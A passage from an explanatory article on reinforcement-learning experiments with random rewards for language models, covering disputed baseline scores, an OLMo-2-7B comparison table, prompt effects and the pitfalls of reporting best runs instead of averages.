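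Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers with official ones, and Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* gives the disputed figures for this model as 49.4% and 64.3%. Starting from 64.3%, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 to 6.5 points and the gain from correct ones from 29.1 to 14.2. The gains would still differ by 7.7 points, because both runs start from the same model. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same group found an irrelevant prompt that improved the model's score by 19.4% over the default prompt without any training.

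### The same random rewards for two models

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the starting model matters by itself. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main training on text and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more selective data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The problems were newly generated arithmetic, so the models can't have memorised them.

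| Answers written by | Model in training | Starting accuracy | Mean gain over 16 runs | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more than the earlier one from either set of answers, so the quality of the answers can't fully explain the gains. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later version already had abilities it didn't reliably use, and that random rewards reinforced them by chance in some runs.

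The best result in a row may not represent the other runs. In the second row, the run that reached 80.0% accounts for nearly all of the mean gain, and the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. Finding that run also required a test with correct answers, so the selection used information that the reward didn't contain. The gains in the last row were more widespread, with a mean of 11.7 points even without the best run.

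The prompt also contributed to the gains under random rewards. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Across 32 runs with random rewards, accuracy on real problems started at 20.5% and ended as high as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. A random-reward control therefore has to use the same model and prompts as the run it checks, and enough seeds to compare averages instead of best results.
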